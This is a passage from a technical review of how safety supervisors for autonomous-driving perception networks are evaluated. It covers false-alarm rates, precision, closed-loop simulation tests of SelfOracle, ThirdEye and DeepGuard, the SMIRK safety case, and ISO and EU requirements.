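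Normal driving also changes after the engineers set the threshold. Leaves fall, lenses get dirty and a supplier replaces the camera. With the gamma curve above, a 10% rise in all scores increases the false alarm rate from 1% to 2.9%, and a 20% rise increases it to 6.6%. The effect can be large. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues set the limits of their image monitor at extreme quantiles, such as 1%, of four image properties, using training images of 22 runways. The monitor rejected 19% of ordinary test images of 79 other runways. Some of those images were outside the operational design domain, which may explain part of the excess.

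Weather causes a similar problem even when the design conditions include it. Suppose 99% of the normal frames are dry and 1% show light rain. A supervisor that raises an alarm on every rainy frame and no dry one has an overall false alarm rate of exactly 1%, but it is useless throughout a rainy trip. The survey *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the current conditions are not a random draw from that data. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of weather, which requires a weather label for every image. The survey found no work that had applied this to the confidence threshold of an object detector in bad weather.

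### Rare outliers and alarms per hour

Many test sets contain about as many outliers as inliers, while on most roads outliers are rare. This changes the precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers, $r$ the share of them that the supervisor catches and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For a supervisor that catches 95% of the outliers at a false alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

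| Outliers among the frames | Precision |
|---|---|
| One in two | 95% |
| One in ten | 68% |
| One in a hundred | 16% |
| One in a thousand | 2% |

In the third row, 10,000 frames include 100 outliers, and the supervisor raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common outliers are. SelfOracle's VAE had an AUROC of 0.924 in changed weather and light, but with the threshold set for 1%, only 32% of its alarms correctly predicted a crash or a departure from the road.

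A false alarm rate is easier to judge as false alarms per hour. A supervisor that decides every three seconds makes 1,200 decisions an hour, so a rate of 1% means 12 false alarms an hour. Limiting it to one false alarm in 100 hours would require a rate of one in 120,000 decisions.

Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of driving. If false alarms occur at random at an average of one per 100 hours, there is a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of seeing none in 300 hours. The tester therefore needs about 300 hours without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. The 17 normal test drives selected from DR(eye)VE last 85 minutes in total. Even with no false alarms on those drives, the tester could only show that the supervisor raises fewer than about two an hour.

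In practice, false alarms come in clusters, so the tester should also count episodes and record how long each lasts. Over an hour of driving, a 1% false-alarm rate could mean 12 short alarms, spread out, or one 36-second alarm in a tunnel. A driver might tolerate the single long alarm but would probably switch off a system that gave the 12 short ones.

### Scoring on the shifted sets

The tester should fix the threshold, and everything else about the supervisor, before opening the shifted sets. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* did all fitting and threshold selection on training data, with related frames kept together, and used the validation data only for the final scores. If a tester adjusts the threshold on the test images, the reported false alarm rate matches the target exactly, often in every condition. A frozen threshold rarely produces an exact match. Three of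 the audit's supervisors, which score how unusual a network's internal values are, flagged 50%, 29% and 16% of the validation frames at their frozen thresholds.

Each condition and each severity needs its own row in the results. Dario and colleagues report results for five image disturbances at three strengths. At the middle strength, their image monitor caught an average of 81% of the runway network's errors across the five disturbances, but only 16% under a blur like frosted glass. Publishing only the average would hide that failure. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving policies rather than supervisors, likewise reports that overall scores hide which factors reduce performance.

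Mixing easy and hard situations can also make a supervisor look better than it is. The audit tested whether supervisors could predict when a path planner's heading would differ from a human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The best supervisor had an AUROC of 0.925. But the planner rarely failed on straight roads and often failed in turns, so even predicting failures from the driving command alone, such as "turn left", gave an AUROC of 0.795. Within sharp curves, all the supervisors performed close to chance, because they had mostly learned to distinguish turns from straight driving.

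The tester should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole drives, as in the comparison of real and synthetic rankings. Suppose a supervisor catches every frame in seven rain drives and none in an eighth, for 87.5% overall. If the tester redraws the eight drives a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results run from 62.5% to 100%. Wrongly treating the 60,000 frames as independent gives an interval from 87.2% to 87.8%. An interval that narrow from a handful of recordings is a sign of this mistake.

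Resampling can't show outcomes that are absent from the original drives. If the supervisor had caught all eight rain drives, every resample would give 100%, even though a supervisor that misses 31% of such drives has a 5% chance of catching eight in a row. Resampling is more useful for comparing two supervisors on the same drives. The audit resampled the drives 2,000 times to test whether adding a mapping network's internal values to a supervisor that already had the network's output improved the AUROC. The change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.008, so the audit found no clear benefit.

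The test should also include a trivial supervisor, for instance one that computes only the average brightness and contrast of each image and raises an alarm when either is outside its usual range. It takes an afternoon to build and provides a baseline for judging a perfect score like the highway VAE's. The image monitor of Dario and colleagues, which is close to such a rule, caught every error under medium and heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. The tester therefore has to report the trivial supervisor's false alarms too.

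Finally, the tester should run the perception network on every labelled test frame and record its errors alongside the supervisor's alarms. Detection rates alone don't show how many errors the supervisor would have stopped, or how many correct readings it would have discarded.

### "Lost in Fog": explanations as an alarm

Some newer driving models output an explanation of their driving, which a supervisor can also monitor. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this on Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first unaltered and then with each of eight disturbances: four strengths of noise, a darker image, a brighter image, light fog and heavy fog. They put the visibility at about 500 m in the light fog and 100 m in the heavy fog.

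Priyadershi and Frtunikj's supervisor raises an alarm if the model's explanation differs by even one word from its explanation for the clean image. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to staying in the lane because nothing needed attention. They counted a case as unsafe if the planned path moved by more than 5 m.

| | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
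| Unsafe cases | 18.1% | 47.3% |
| Unsafe cases caught (recall) | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| False alarm rate | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Precision | 81.9% | 84.1% |
| AUROC | 0.864 | 0.749 |

The supervisor got worse as the fog thickened. In 1,000 scenes, it would miss about 43 unsafe cases in light fog and 189 in heavy fog. Its precision still rose, because unsafe cases were much more common in heavy fog. If they had stayed at 18.1% of scenes, as in light fog, precision would have fallen to about 57%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the alarm reliable because its precision stays high in all eight conditions, but precision depends on how often the disturbances make the path unsafe.

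Light fog changed 16.9% of the explanations, and the weakest noise, which hardly affected the accuracy of the path, changed 18.1%. Almost any small change to the pixels might have a similar effect, so the light fog result may have little to do with fog.

The word "unsafe" is also too strong. The 5 m appears to be the combined distance over all 64 points of the path, or $5/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.6$ m per point. That fits the small loss of accuracy in heavy fog, where the average distance from the path actually driven rose only from 2.00 m to 2.09 m. If the model sensibly slowed down in the fog, that could also change its path enough to count as unsafe.

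A car couldn't use this supervisor as tested because the car would have no clean copy of a foggy scene to compare it with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the explanations of consecutive frames instead, or training a small classifier to predict large path changes from the explanation, but they tested neither. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene on a data-centre graphics processor. The fog was synthetic, and the model's decisions did not affect the next image. I take the study as evidence that explanations contain a useful signal in mild disturbances, and that it weakens in severe ones.

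### Recent comparisons of supervisors

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* is the broadest recent comparison on driving images. Its supervisors use a large pre-trained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then estimate how common that list is among the Cityscapes training images. One way to estimate this is with a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly converts the numbers into a bell-curve distribution. Uncommon lists get high anomaly scores. The table gives AUROCs for the best of these supervisors, which uses the object-finding model Grounding DINO, and for some older methods that use a segmentation network.

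| Supervisor | Real obstacles | Synthetic objects | Synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how evenly the softmax shares are spread) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ODIN | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Nearest neighbours among training features | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO with normalizing flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

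GradNorm was nearly perfect on synthetic weather but worse than chance on synthetic objects, so a tester who tried only fog and rain would have chosen it. Grounding DINO was the best in all four columns, but not in real rain. The next table compares it with a CLIP-based supervisor that also uses a normalizing flow, showing the share of outliers each misses when it accepts 95% of the inliers.

| Condition | CLIP | Grounding DINO |
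|---|---|---|
| Weaker synthetic fog | 67% | 36% |
| Stronger synthetic fog | 21% | 0% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 47% | 5% |
| Synthetic rain | 4% | 0% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 22% | 35% |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 3% | 4% |

The synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, while the real images show only rain in the scene, which probably explains why the real rain was harder. (The paper gives the fog strengths as 0.05 and 0.2. These match none of the dataset's densities, and probably stand for 0.005 and 0.02 per metre, or visibilities of about 600 and 150 m.)

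These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the tables show the pre-trained models that did best on the test images, out of more than a dozen versions, and the 95% threshold comes from the test inliers. Neither table includes a brightness rule.

Catching network errors was harder than detecting the shift. The Grounding DINO supervisor separated Indian streets from Cityscapes almost perfectly, but rejecting the half of the Indian images it rated least familiar raised a segmentation network's intersection over union only from 43.6% to 46.9%. Rejecting the least familiar three-quarters raised it to 49.4%.

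The gap was even larger in the 2026 audit of planners. The audit tested how well supervisors predicted paths that caused a collision or were far from the human driver's. Supervisors had an AUROC of 0.50 when they scored how unusual the planner's image features were. A small network reached 0.90 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. However, the network learned from labelled failures, which the novelty scores did not use. The audit also did not test changes of weather.

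In their master's thesis, *Enhancing safety in AI-based object detection for autonomous vehicles through out-of-distribution monitoring*, Chen and Wang (2025) compared raw images with a detector's hidden-layer values in CARLA and favoured the hidden layers. Their outliers included pictures of animals unrelated to driving, which are much easier to detect than light rain. In the runway experiment, by contrast, the monitor that used the network's last layer caught only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise, although it had been the more efficient choice on ordinary images.

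No method performs best in all of these conditions. Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow is a strong candidate for detecting a change of scene, but a team that expects rain should test it against CLIP on real rain. A team that mainly wants to stop errors should also try a supervisor trained on the network's own failures, and test it in weather that the training data did not contain.

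## Testing the supervisor while a simulated car drives

In a closed-loop test, the perception network steers a simulated car, so each error changes the images the camera records next. Testers can check whether the car crashes and whether the supervisor raises an alarm early enough to prevent it. An offline test, which uses stored images, can show that a supervisor raises an alarm in fog, but not whether the car would have crashed there or whether the alarm came in time.

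Two steering networks can have the same average error in an offline test on stored images and still drive differently in simulation. Suppose both differ from a human driver by 1° on every image. One errs to the left and right in turn, so its errors roughly cancel out and the car stays in its lane. The other always errs to the left, so its car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the view is rare in the training images and the errors may grow. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, who built the supervisor SelfOracle, therefore define a misbehaviour by what the car does. They point out that nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new scene, or how large a deviation matters.

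Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing of driving networks in 2020. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) cites that work as evidence that networks make similar predictions on simulated and real images. This supports using a simulator, but it doesn't settle whether an offline test is enough, because a network can make similar predictions on both kinds of image and still drift off the road.

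### SelfOracle: 72 drives through changing weather

To test SelfOracle's autoencoders, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues modified the online school Udacity's driving simulator so that the weather changed during the drive. Rain increased from 100 to 10,000 particles a second and decreased again in 60-second cycles. Fog and snow varied in the same way, and the light went through a day and a night in 60 seconds.

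Three steering networks (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) were trained on sunny laps until each could drive several laps without a mistake. Each network then drove two laps on each of three tracks in each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were sun, the day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each of the three kinds of weather. The top speed was 30 mph. Whenever the car hit something or left the road, the simulator recorded the event and put the car back. The simulations produced 778,592 images and 765 collisions and road departures.

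The short cycles expose each stretch of track to many conditions. In the combined runs, however, the two cycles have equal length, so the heaviest rain always comes at the same time of day.

### Which alarms count

The labels depend on how long before a misbehaviour the alarm comes. The simulator recorded 10 to 12 frames a second. If the car crashes at frame 1,000, the labels are:

| Frames | Duration | Label | An alarm here counts as |
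|---|---|---|---|
| 919 and earlier | Windows of about 3 seconds | Normal | False |
| 920–949 | About 3 seconds | Anomalous | Correct |
| 950–999 | Over 4 seconds | Reaction period | Nothing |
| 1,001–1,060 | Over 5 seconds | Recovery period | Nothing |

An alarm two seconds before the crash earns no credit because it leaves too little time to act, and one ten seconds before counts as false, even though it might still be useful to a passenger. The recovery period keeps scoring from restarting before the car is safely back on the road, but it also removes some crashes from the test. The best supervisor's results cover only 526 of the 765 events, probably because many of the others followed too soon after an earlier one.

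Four seconds is a reasonable reaction period at 30 mph, because a car that slows by 4 metres per second every second on a wet road needs 3.4 seconds to stop. From 70 mph it needs 7.8 seconds, so a supervisor that warns just early enough on these tracks would warn too late on a highway.

### What the 77% means

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of the misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead. The figure comes from the VAE with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate:

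| Steering network | Misbehaviours scored | Caught | False alarm rate, changed conditions | False alarm rate, sun | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 76% | 13% | 4% | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 76% | 14% | 5% | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 81% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 526 | 77% | 12% | 5% | 28% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but in the detailed results the VAE caught only 56% with the threshold set for that rate.

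On the DAVE-2 drives, 149 alarms came before a misbehaviour and 304 did not, so only about one alarm in three was correct. The main reason is that a car often copes with rain. SelfOracle raises an alarm because the image is unlike the sunny training images, but the steering network still keeps the car on the road. Chauffeur had the fewest misbehaviours and SelfOracle caught the largest share of them, yet precision was lowest, because SelfOracle uses only the camera image and doesn't take into account how well the steering network drives.

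The false alarm rate also leaves out a lot of alarm time. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues assume that an alarm starts a recovery manoeuvre, so if false alarms follow directly on one another, they count only the first. Their results make it possible to estimate how many they dropped. For an autoencoder that never raised an alarm, they list 4,282 normal windows from the DAVE-2 drives in changed conditions. For the VAE they list 2,274. If the 2,008 missing windows are all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the VAE was in alarm for 2,312 of the 4,282 windows:

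$$\frac{304 + 2008}{4282} \approx 54\%$$

A supervisor that raised alarms at random 54% of the time would catch about 54% of the misbehaviours. The VAE's 76% is better than that, but it is much less impressive with a false alarm rate of 54% than with one of 13%. The published AUROC of 0.902 probably leaves out the repeats too, because a curve through 54% false alarms and 76% detections can't have an area above 0.87.

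No car pulled over after the first alarm, so dropping the repeated alarms is hard to justify. The networks steered in closed loop, and the supervisors scored the recorded frames afterwards, partly to allow a fair comparison with DeepRoad's input check. DeepRoad caught 33% of the misbehaviours at a false alarm rate of 10%. The experiment therefore shows when SelfOracle would have raised an alarm, but it did not test whether braking or a handover would have kept the car safe.

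The "six seconds" also needs care. When Stocco, Weiss and colleagues lengthened the reaction period to 60 frames, SelfOracle's performance hardly fell. They found this surprising and warn that it may be due to the tracks, where the weather worsens smoothly by design. In a 60-second rain cycle, the rain six seconds before a crash is nearly as heavy as at the crash. SelfOracle may therefore be detecting heavy rain in general rather than a coming crash. A tester could check this by comparing the alarm rate before crashes with the rate at moments of equally heavy rain when the car stayed on the road. The tester could also compare SelfOracle with a rule that raises an alarm whenever the simulator's rain setting exceeds a fixed value.

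### Reading the steering network

A supervisor that sees only the image has little chance of noticing that a badly trained network is about to fail on a sunny day. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, addressed this with attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering. If $f(x)$ is the steering angle for image $x$, the map is the derivative of $f$ with respect to each pixel, averaged over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\varepsilon_i$:

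$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

In normal driving, the large values are mostly on the lane edges, but before a failure more of them are in the background. ThirdEye turns each map into an anomaly score, which is the average value, the average change since the last frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving.

The paper's formula for the average change, as printed, uses signed differences, so increases and decreases cancel. If the values on a lane edge and a tree go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the average change is zero, although the network has stopped using the lane. The program may use absolute differences instead.

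Stocco, Nunes and colleagues tested ThirdEye in the Udacity simulator on more than 350 failures. Weather and light caused some of them. Others happened in sunny conditions, when the car was driven by mutants, which are networks with faults deliberately introduced in training. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds ahead. It predicted 85% more of the mutants' failures than SelfOracle did.

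Uncertainty is another signal from inside the network. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested two ways to measure it. The first, the method from "Mind the Gap!", runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The second, a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their steering angles vary.

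Suppose five copies steer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a sunny bend. Their average is 2.0 degrees and their standard deviation is 0.06. In fog they steer −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5 degrees. The standard deviation rises to 2.3, but the average is still 2.0, so someone who saw only the average would not notice the change.

Grewal and colleagues used recordings from the ThirdEye work, which contain 265 failures, and reran SelfOracle and ThirdEye on them. The table gives averages over severe weather, milder weather and mutants.

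| Supervisor | Precision | Caught 1 s ahead | Caught 3 s ahead | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 100% | 84% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 100% | 84% | 2.5 ms |
| One network run 32 times | 37% | 98% | 83% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 94% | 64% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 93% | 82% | 105 times as long as an ensemble |

The ensembles did best, and five networks caught almost as many failures as 50. In severe weather, however, the five-network ensemble's precision was only 42%, so the abstract's claim that ensembles caught most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with few networks, is too generous.

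Grewal and colleagues are also unclear about what their precision figures measure. They write in one place that they counted false alarms on sunny drives, and in another that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. A strict threshold can easily give high precision in the sun, but high precision in rain would mean that the ensemble can distinguish rain the car can handle from rain it can't. They also chose each method's threshold by its results on these same failures, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

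The ensemble seems to have scored images of another network's failures, because the failures were already on record and Grewal and colleagues had to train new copies of DAVE-2 to measure uncertainty. With the mutants, the ensemble may have responded to an unusual view of the road as the car drifted, rather than to a fault inside the network that was steering. Such an alarm is still useful, but it might come later than one based on the faulty network itself.

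The ranking of the older methods depends on the test. ThirdEye beat SelfOracle in ThirdEye's own paper, but SelfOracle did better overall in the rerun, which used different thresholds and adjusted the time windows to each recording's frame rate. SelfOracle was better in changed weather, while ThirdEye was only partly better on mutants. It caught 95% of the mutants' failures, compared with SelfOracle's 57%, but its precision was 43%, compared with 65%. A team should therefore compare supervisors on the kind of failure it worries about most.

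More recently, researchers have tried to forecast failures. In 2025, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand published a method for monitoring learned components by forecasting safety metrics over time. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies forecasts to testing.

### Letting the supervisor act

Like SelfOracle, Hussain and colleagues' supervisor, DeepGuard, uses an autoencoder in the Udacity simulator, but unlike SelfOracle, it intervenes during the drive. If the reconstruction error is between 0.05 and 0.059, DeepGuard waits briefly and then issues a lane departure warning. From 0.059 it slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands control to the driver.

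| Steering network | Misbehaviours predicted | Prevented, of those predicted | Prevented, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 94% | 91% | 85% |
| DAVE-2 | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| Epoch | 80% | 89% | 71% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The headline figure of 89% covers only the misbehaviours that DeepGuard predicted, so with Epoch nearly three in ten of all misbehaviours would still happen.

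Hussain and colleagues don't explain how they knew that a misbehaviour would have happened without the intervention. Once a car has braked, nobody can see whether it would have crashed. They also set the limit for emergency braking at 0.069 because most collisions in their experiment happened above that value, so the limit may not suit other tracks. Their comparison with SelfOracle uses that paper's published figures beside their own new recordings, and some of the improvement may come from the different drives. (They also describe SelfOracle's recovery period as a safety measure that starts too late. It is only a scoring rule.)

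To measure prevention, a tester can run each drive twice from the same starting state, once with the supervisor's interventions switched off and once with them on:

| Interventions off | Interventions on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Prevented |
| Crash | Crash | Missed, or too late |
| No crash | No crash | No benefit, and perhaps a needless stop |
| No crash | Crash | Caused by the intervention |

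Suppose 40 of 100 drives end in a crash without interventions and 10 with them. The difference of 30 could mean that the supervisor prevented 33 crashes and caused 3. The tester can find those 3 only by comparing the results of each drive with and without interventions. The tester should also repeat some drives with the interventions off both times, because if the outcome varies between identical runs, the supervisor will seem to have prevented some crashes that were avoided by chance.

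The simulated road also needs other traffic. Hussain and colleagues counted only collisions with the roadside and departures from the lane, so a needless emergency stop did not worsen their results.

### Retraining the supervisor as conditions change

If a car regularly drives well in light rain but its supervisor still raises alarms, engineers can add images from those drives to the supervisor's training data to stop the false alarms. Grewal and colleagues mention two earlier works by Stocco and Tonella that use this method, called continual learning, to reduce the false alarms of a supervisor that doesn't use the network's internal values.

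The supervisor may learn to accept rain before the steering network learns to drive safely in it. An autoencoder retrained on images of light rain may also rebuild images of heavy rain better, which lowers their anomaly scores. A tester should therefore add only images from drives that the network completed safely, refit the threshold on separate drives, and repeat the tests in heavy rain. If the supervisor caught 80% of the crashes in heavy rain before retraining and catches only 50% afterwards, the reduction in false alarms does not justify the additional missed crashes.

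Successful retraining may prove little, as a test with a real car illustrates. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 driving towards a person on the ground in a parking lot. The anomaly monitor flagged the person's unusual posture, and the car made an emergency stop and recorded the scene. The team then retrained the perception model on the recording. On the second run, the model recognised the person and the monitor did not flag an anomaly.

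The scene was the same in both runs, so the model may have learned to recognize only this person in this parking lot. A better test would use another person lying on another road. The team presumably retrained the anomaly monitor as well, since it works on camera images, but the paper doesn't say so. It also doesn't describe how the car dealt with the person on the second run, when there was no emergency stop.

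### The switch to a fallback

In the architecture that Aslam and colleagues propose, one monitor compares several perception models, and the system leaves out any that disagree with the majority. If the anomaly monitor flags the scene as unfamiliar, the car switches to a simpler perception method that doesn't use machine learning. This method groups lidar points and matches each group to a basic shape, either a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue with restrictions or make a controlled stop.

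In the parking lot, the team tested each monitor separately. To test the comparison monitor, they put a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues say they have not yet validated the switch to the fallback. They also give no false alarm rates, because they designed the test to be qualitative.

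This leaves the hardest part of the design unresolved. A person lying on the road doesn't look much like an upright cylinder, so the fallback might miss the person who triggered the alarm. The test car also had only two perception models, so there was no majority to follow when they disagreed. The car could stop, but the system had no way to choose the better model and drive on.

The timing of the switch to the fallback also needs testing. If the fallback takes half a second to produce its first list of objects, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres using information the supervisor has just rejected. The two methods may also place the same vehicle at slightly different distances, so that it seems to jump when the switch happens. If the anomaly score hovers around the threshold, this could happen repeatedly. SelfOracle's 60-second weather cycles would be a good test of repeated switching, because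 they can push the score above the threshold and back below it every minute.

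## Using the results in a safety argument

Manufacturers use a safety case to connect a supervisor's test results to the conclusion that a car is safe enough, which the results alone do not show. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. Engineers list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component. A test result is evidence if it shows that a component meets one of its requirements.

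A reviewer can therefore object that the test does not show that the component meets the requirement, or that the requirement is too weak to control the hazard. Most published supervisor tests report an AUROC without any requirement to compare it with, so a reviewer cannot assess the second objection.

### SMIRK: a complete case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a supervised perception network. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator used for the highway test. The team followed AMLAS, a University of York process that requires 34 documents, ranging from a description of the system to a log of its known errors.

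The safety analysis of SMIRK identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something harmless, which is called ghost braking. The analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case, while the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

SMIRK makes its decision in this order:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds.
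2. The perception network, a YOLOv5 object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds the part of the image around the detection and rejects the object if the reconstruction error is too large.
4. If the autoencoder accepts the object, a set of simple rules checks that the detection is physically plausible (pedestrians do not fly, for example).
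5. The car brakes with full force.

SMIRK's supervisor is required to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". Its alarms stop the car from braking, whereas alarms from the supervisors described so far lead to braking or a handover. This makes a false alarm on a real pedestrian especially dangerous. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

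The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with eight pedestrian models and 100 with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. They used each model in only one of three data sets. The development set had a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in business clothes and the cylinder. The final verification set had a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. Engineers from a different company ran the final verification.

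The table gives results for objects within 80 m. A false positive here is a detection whose box overlaps too little, or not at all, with any real pedestrian.

| | Internal test, network alone | With supervisor | Final verification, network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
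| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the required limit on false positives in both tests. Adding the supervisor, which rejected all the basic shapes, brought SMIRK within the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

In the final verification, the supervisor removed 307 false positives but also threw away 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians (second row), all of them less than 50 m from the car. In the internal test, it had thrown away only 20.

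Of the 2,762 lost detections, 2,546 were of men, and the only man in the verification set was the construction worker. Nobody in the development set wore work clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him for the same reason that it rejected the pyramid. All the pedestrian models follow the same scripted scenarios, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images within 50 m. The supervisor rejected the worker in roughly 9% of his images. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images at that distance, but SMIRK passed because the average over all three models was 3.2%.

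Another problem in the last row is that the limit is inconsistent. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, SMIRK misses the pedestrian in no more than one frame, which allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences. The results use a limit of 3%. With the supervisor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. This may be a slip in the text rather than a changed limit, but a reviewer would have to find out which limit applies before accepting the safety case.

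The team then tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, and repeated each one once with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. These tests are a useful check that the parts work together, but there are few of them. Even if the 26 tests with shapes were a random sample, a system that brakes for 11% of such objects would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

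### The limits of the SMIRK claim

Borg and colleagues restrict the claim to a very small operational design domain: a rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that they have not systematically analysed which parts of the safety case would apply to one.

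The SMIRK team is most cautious about the negative examples, the things SMIRK should not brake for. On a real road these include dogs, bins, signs and shadows, but in the simulator they were only five geometric shapes. The team gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and warns that better signatures might have changed the system test results. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

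These results do not show how well the supervisor works in fog. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a cone filled too little of the image to change the reconstruction error much, so they switched to the area around the detected object. The supervisor therefore runs only after the network has detected something. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the network detects nothing and the supervisor has no image to check.

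The safety argument also depends on whether a driver is watching the road and can brake. If so, it may be reasonable to give up some correct detections to prevent ghost braking. That trade would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver.

### What the standards and regulations require

The car industry's established safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. A perception network can miss a pedestrian in fog without any such malfunction, even though the camera works and the computer runs the network as trained. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of hazard. It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, and ISO published it in June 2022.

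Under ISO 21448, fog is a possible triggering condition, a circumstance that can lead a working system to behave dangerously. In the process Borg and colleagues summarize, engineers first analyse the risk and its triggering conditions. If the expected response is not acceptable, they change the system or restrict its use. They then verify that the system handles known hazardous scenarios and validate it by looking for unknown ones. Finally, they judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

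Tests on simulated fog scenes belong to verification, because someone has to identify fog as a relevant condition before simulating it. They provide little evidence about the chance of meeting a dangerous condition that nobody listed. To estimate that chance, the manufacturer needs long drives on ordinary roads or a broad search in simulation.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety requirements for an AI component, the quality and completeness of its data, protective measures in the surrounding system (such as a supervisor), testing, monitoring after release and the evidence for the safety argument. Neither document sets a detection rate that a supervisor must reach, so the manufacturer has to propose and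 justify one.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires a manufacturer that relies on simulated tests to show that its simulation toolchain is credible, and it divides credibility into five properties. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving use the same five, and UN Regulation No. 171, on assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, contains similar principles. The right-hand column applies the five properties to a fog test.

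| Property | General meaning | Question for a fog test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the toolchain can simulate, and the associated risks | Does the fog affect every sensor the car uses, or only the camera? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data | Does contrast fall with distance as in real fog of the same visibility? |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Do the fog settings give the intended visibility in this software version? |
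| Usability | The training and experience its users need | Could another team set up the same test and get the same result? |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the system and its operational design domain | Do the simulated roads, lights and traffic match those where the car will drive? |

Realistic pictures are only part of what an approval authority considers. The earlier comparison of matched real and synthetic scenes mainly provides evidence of accuracy.

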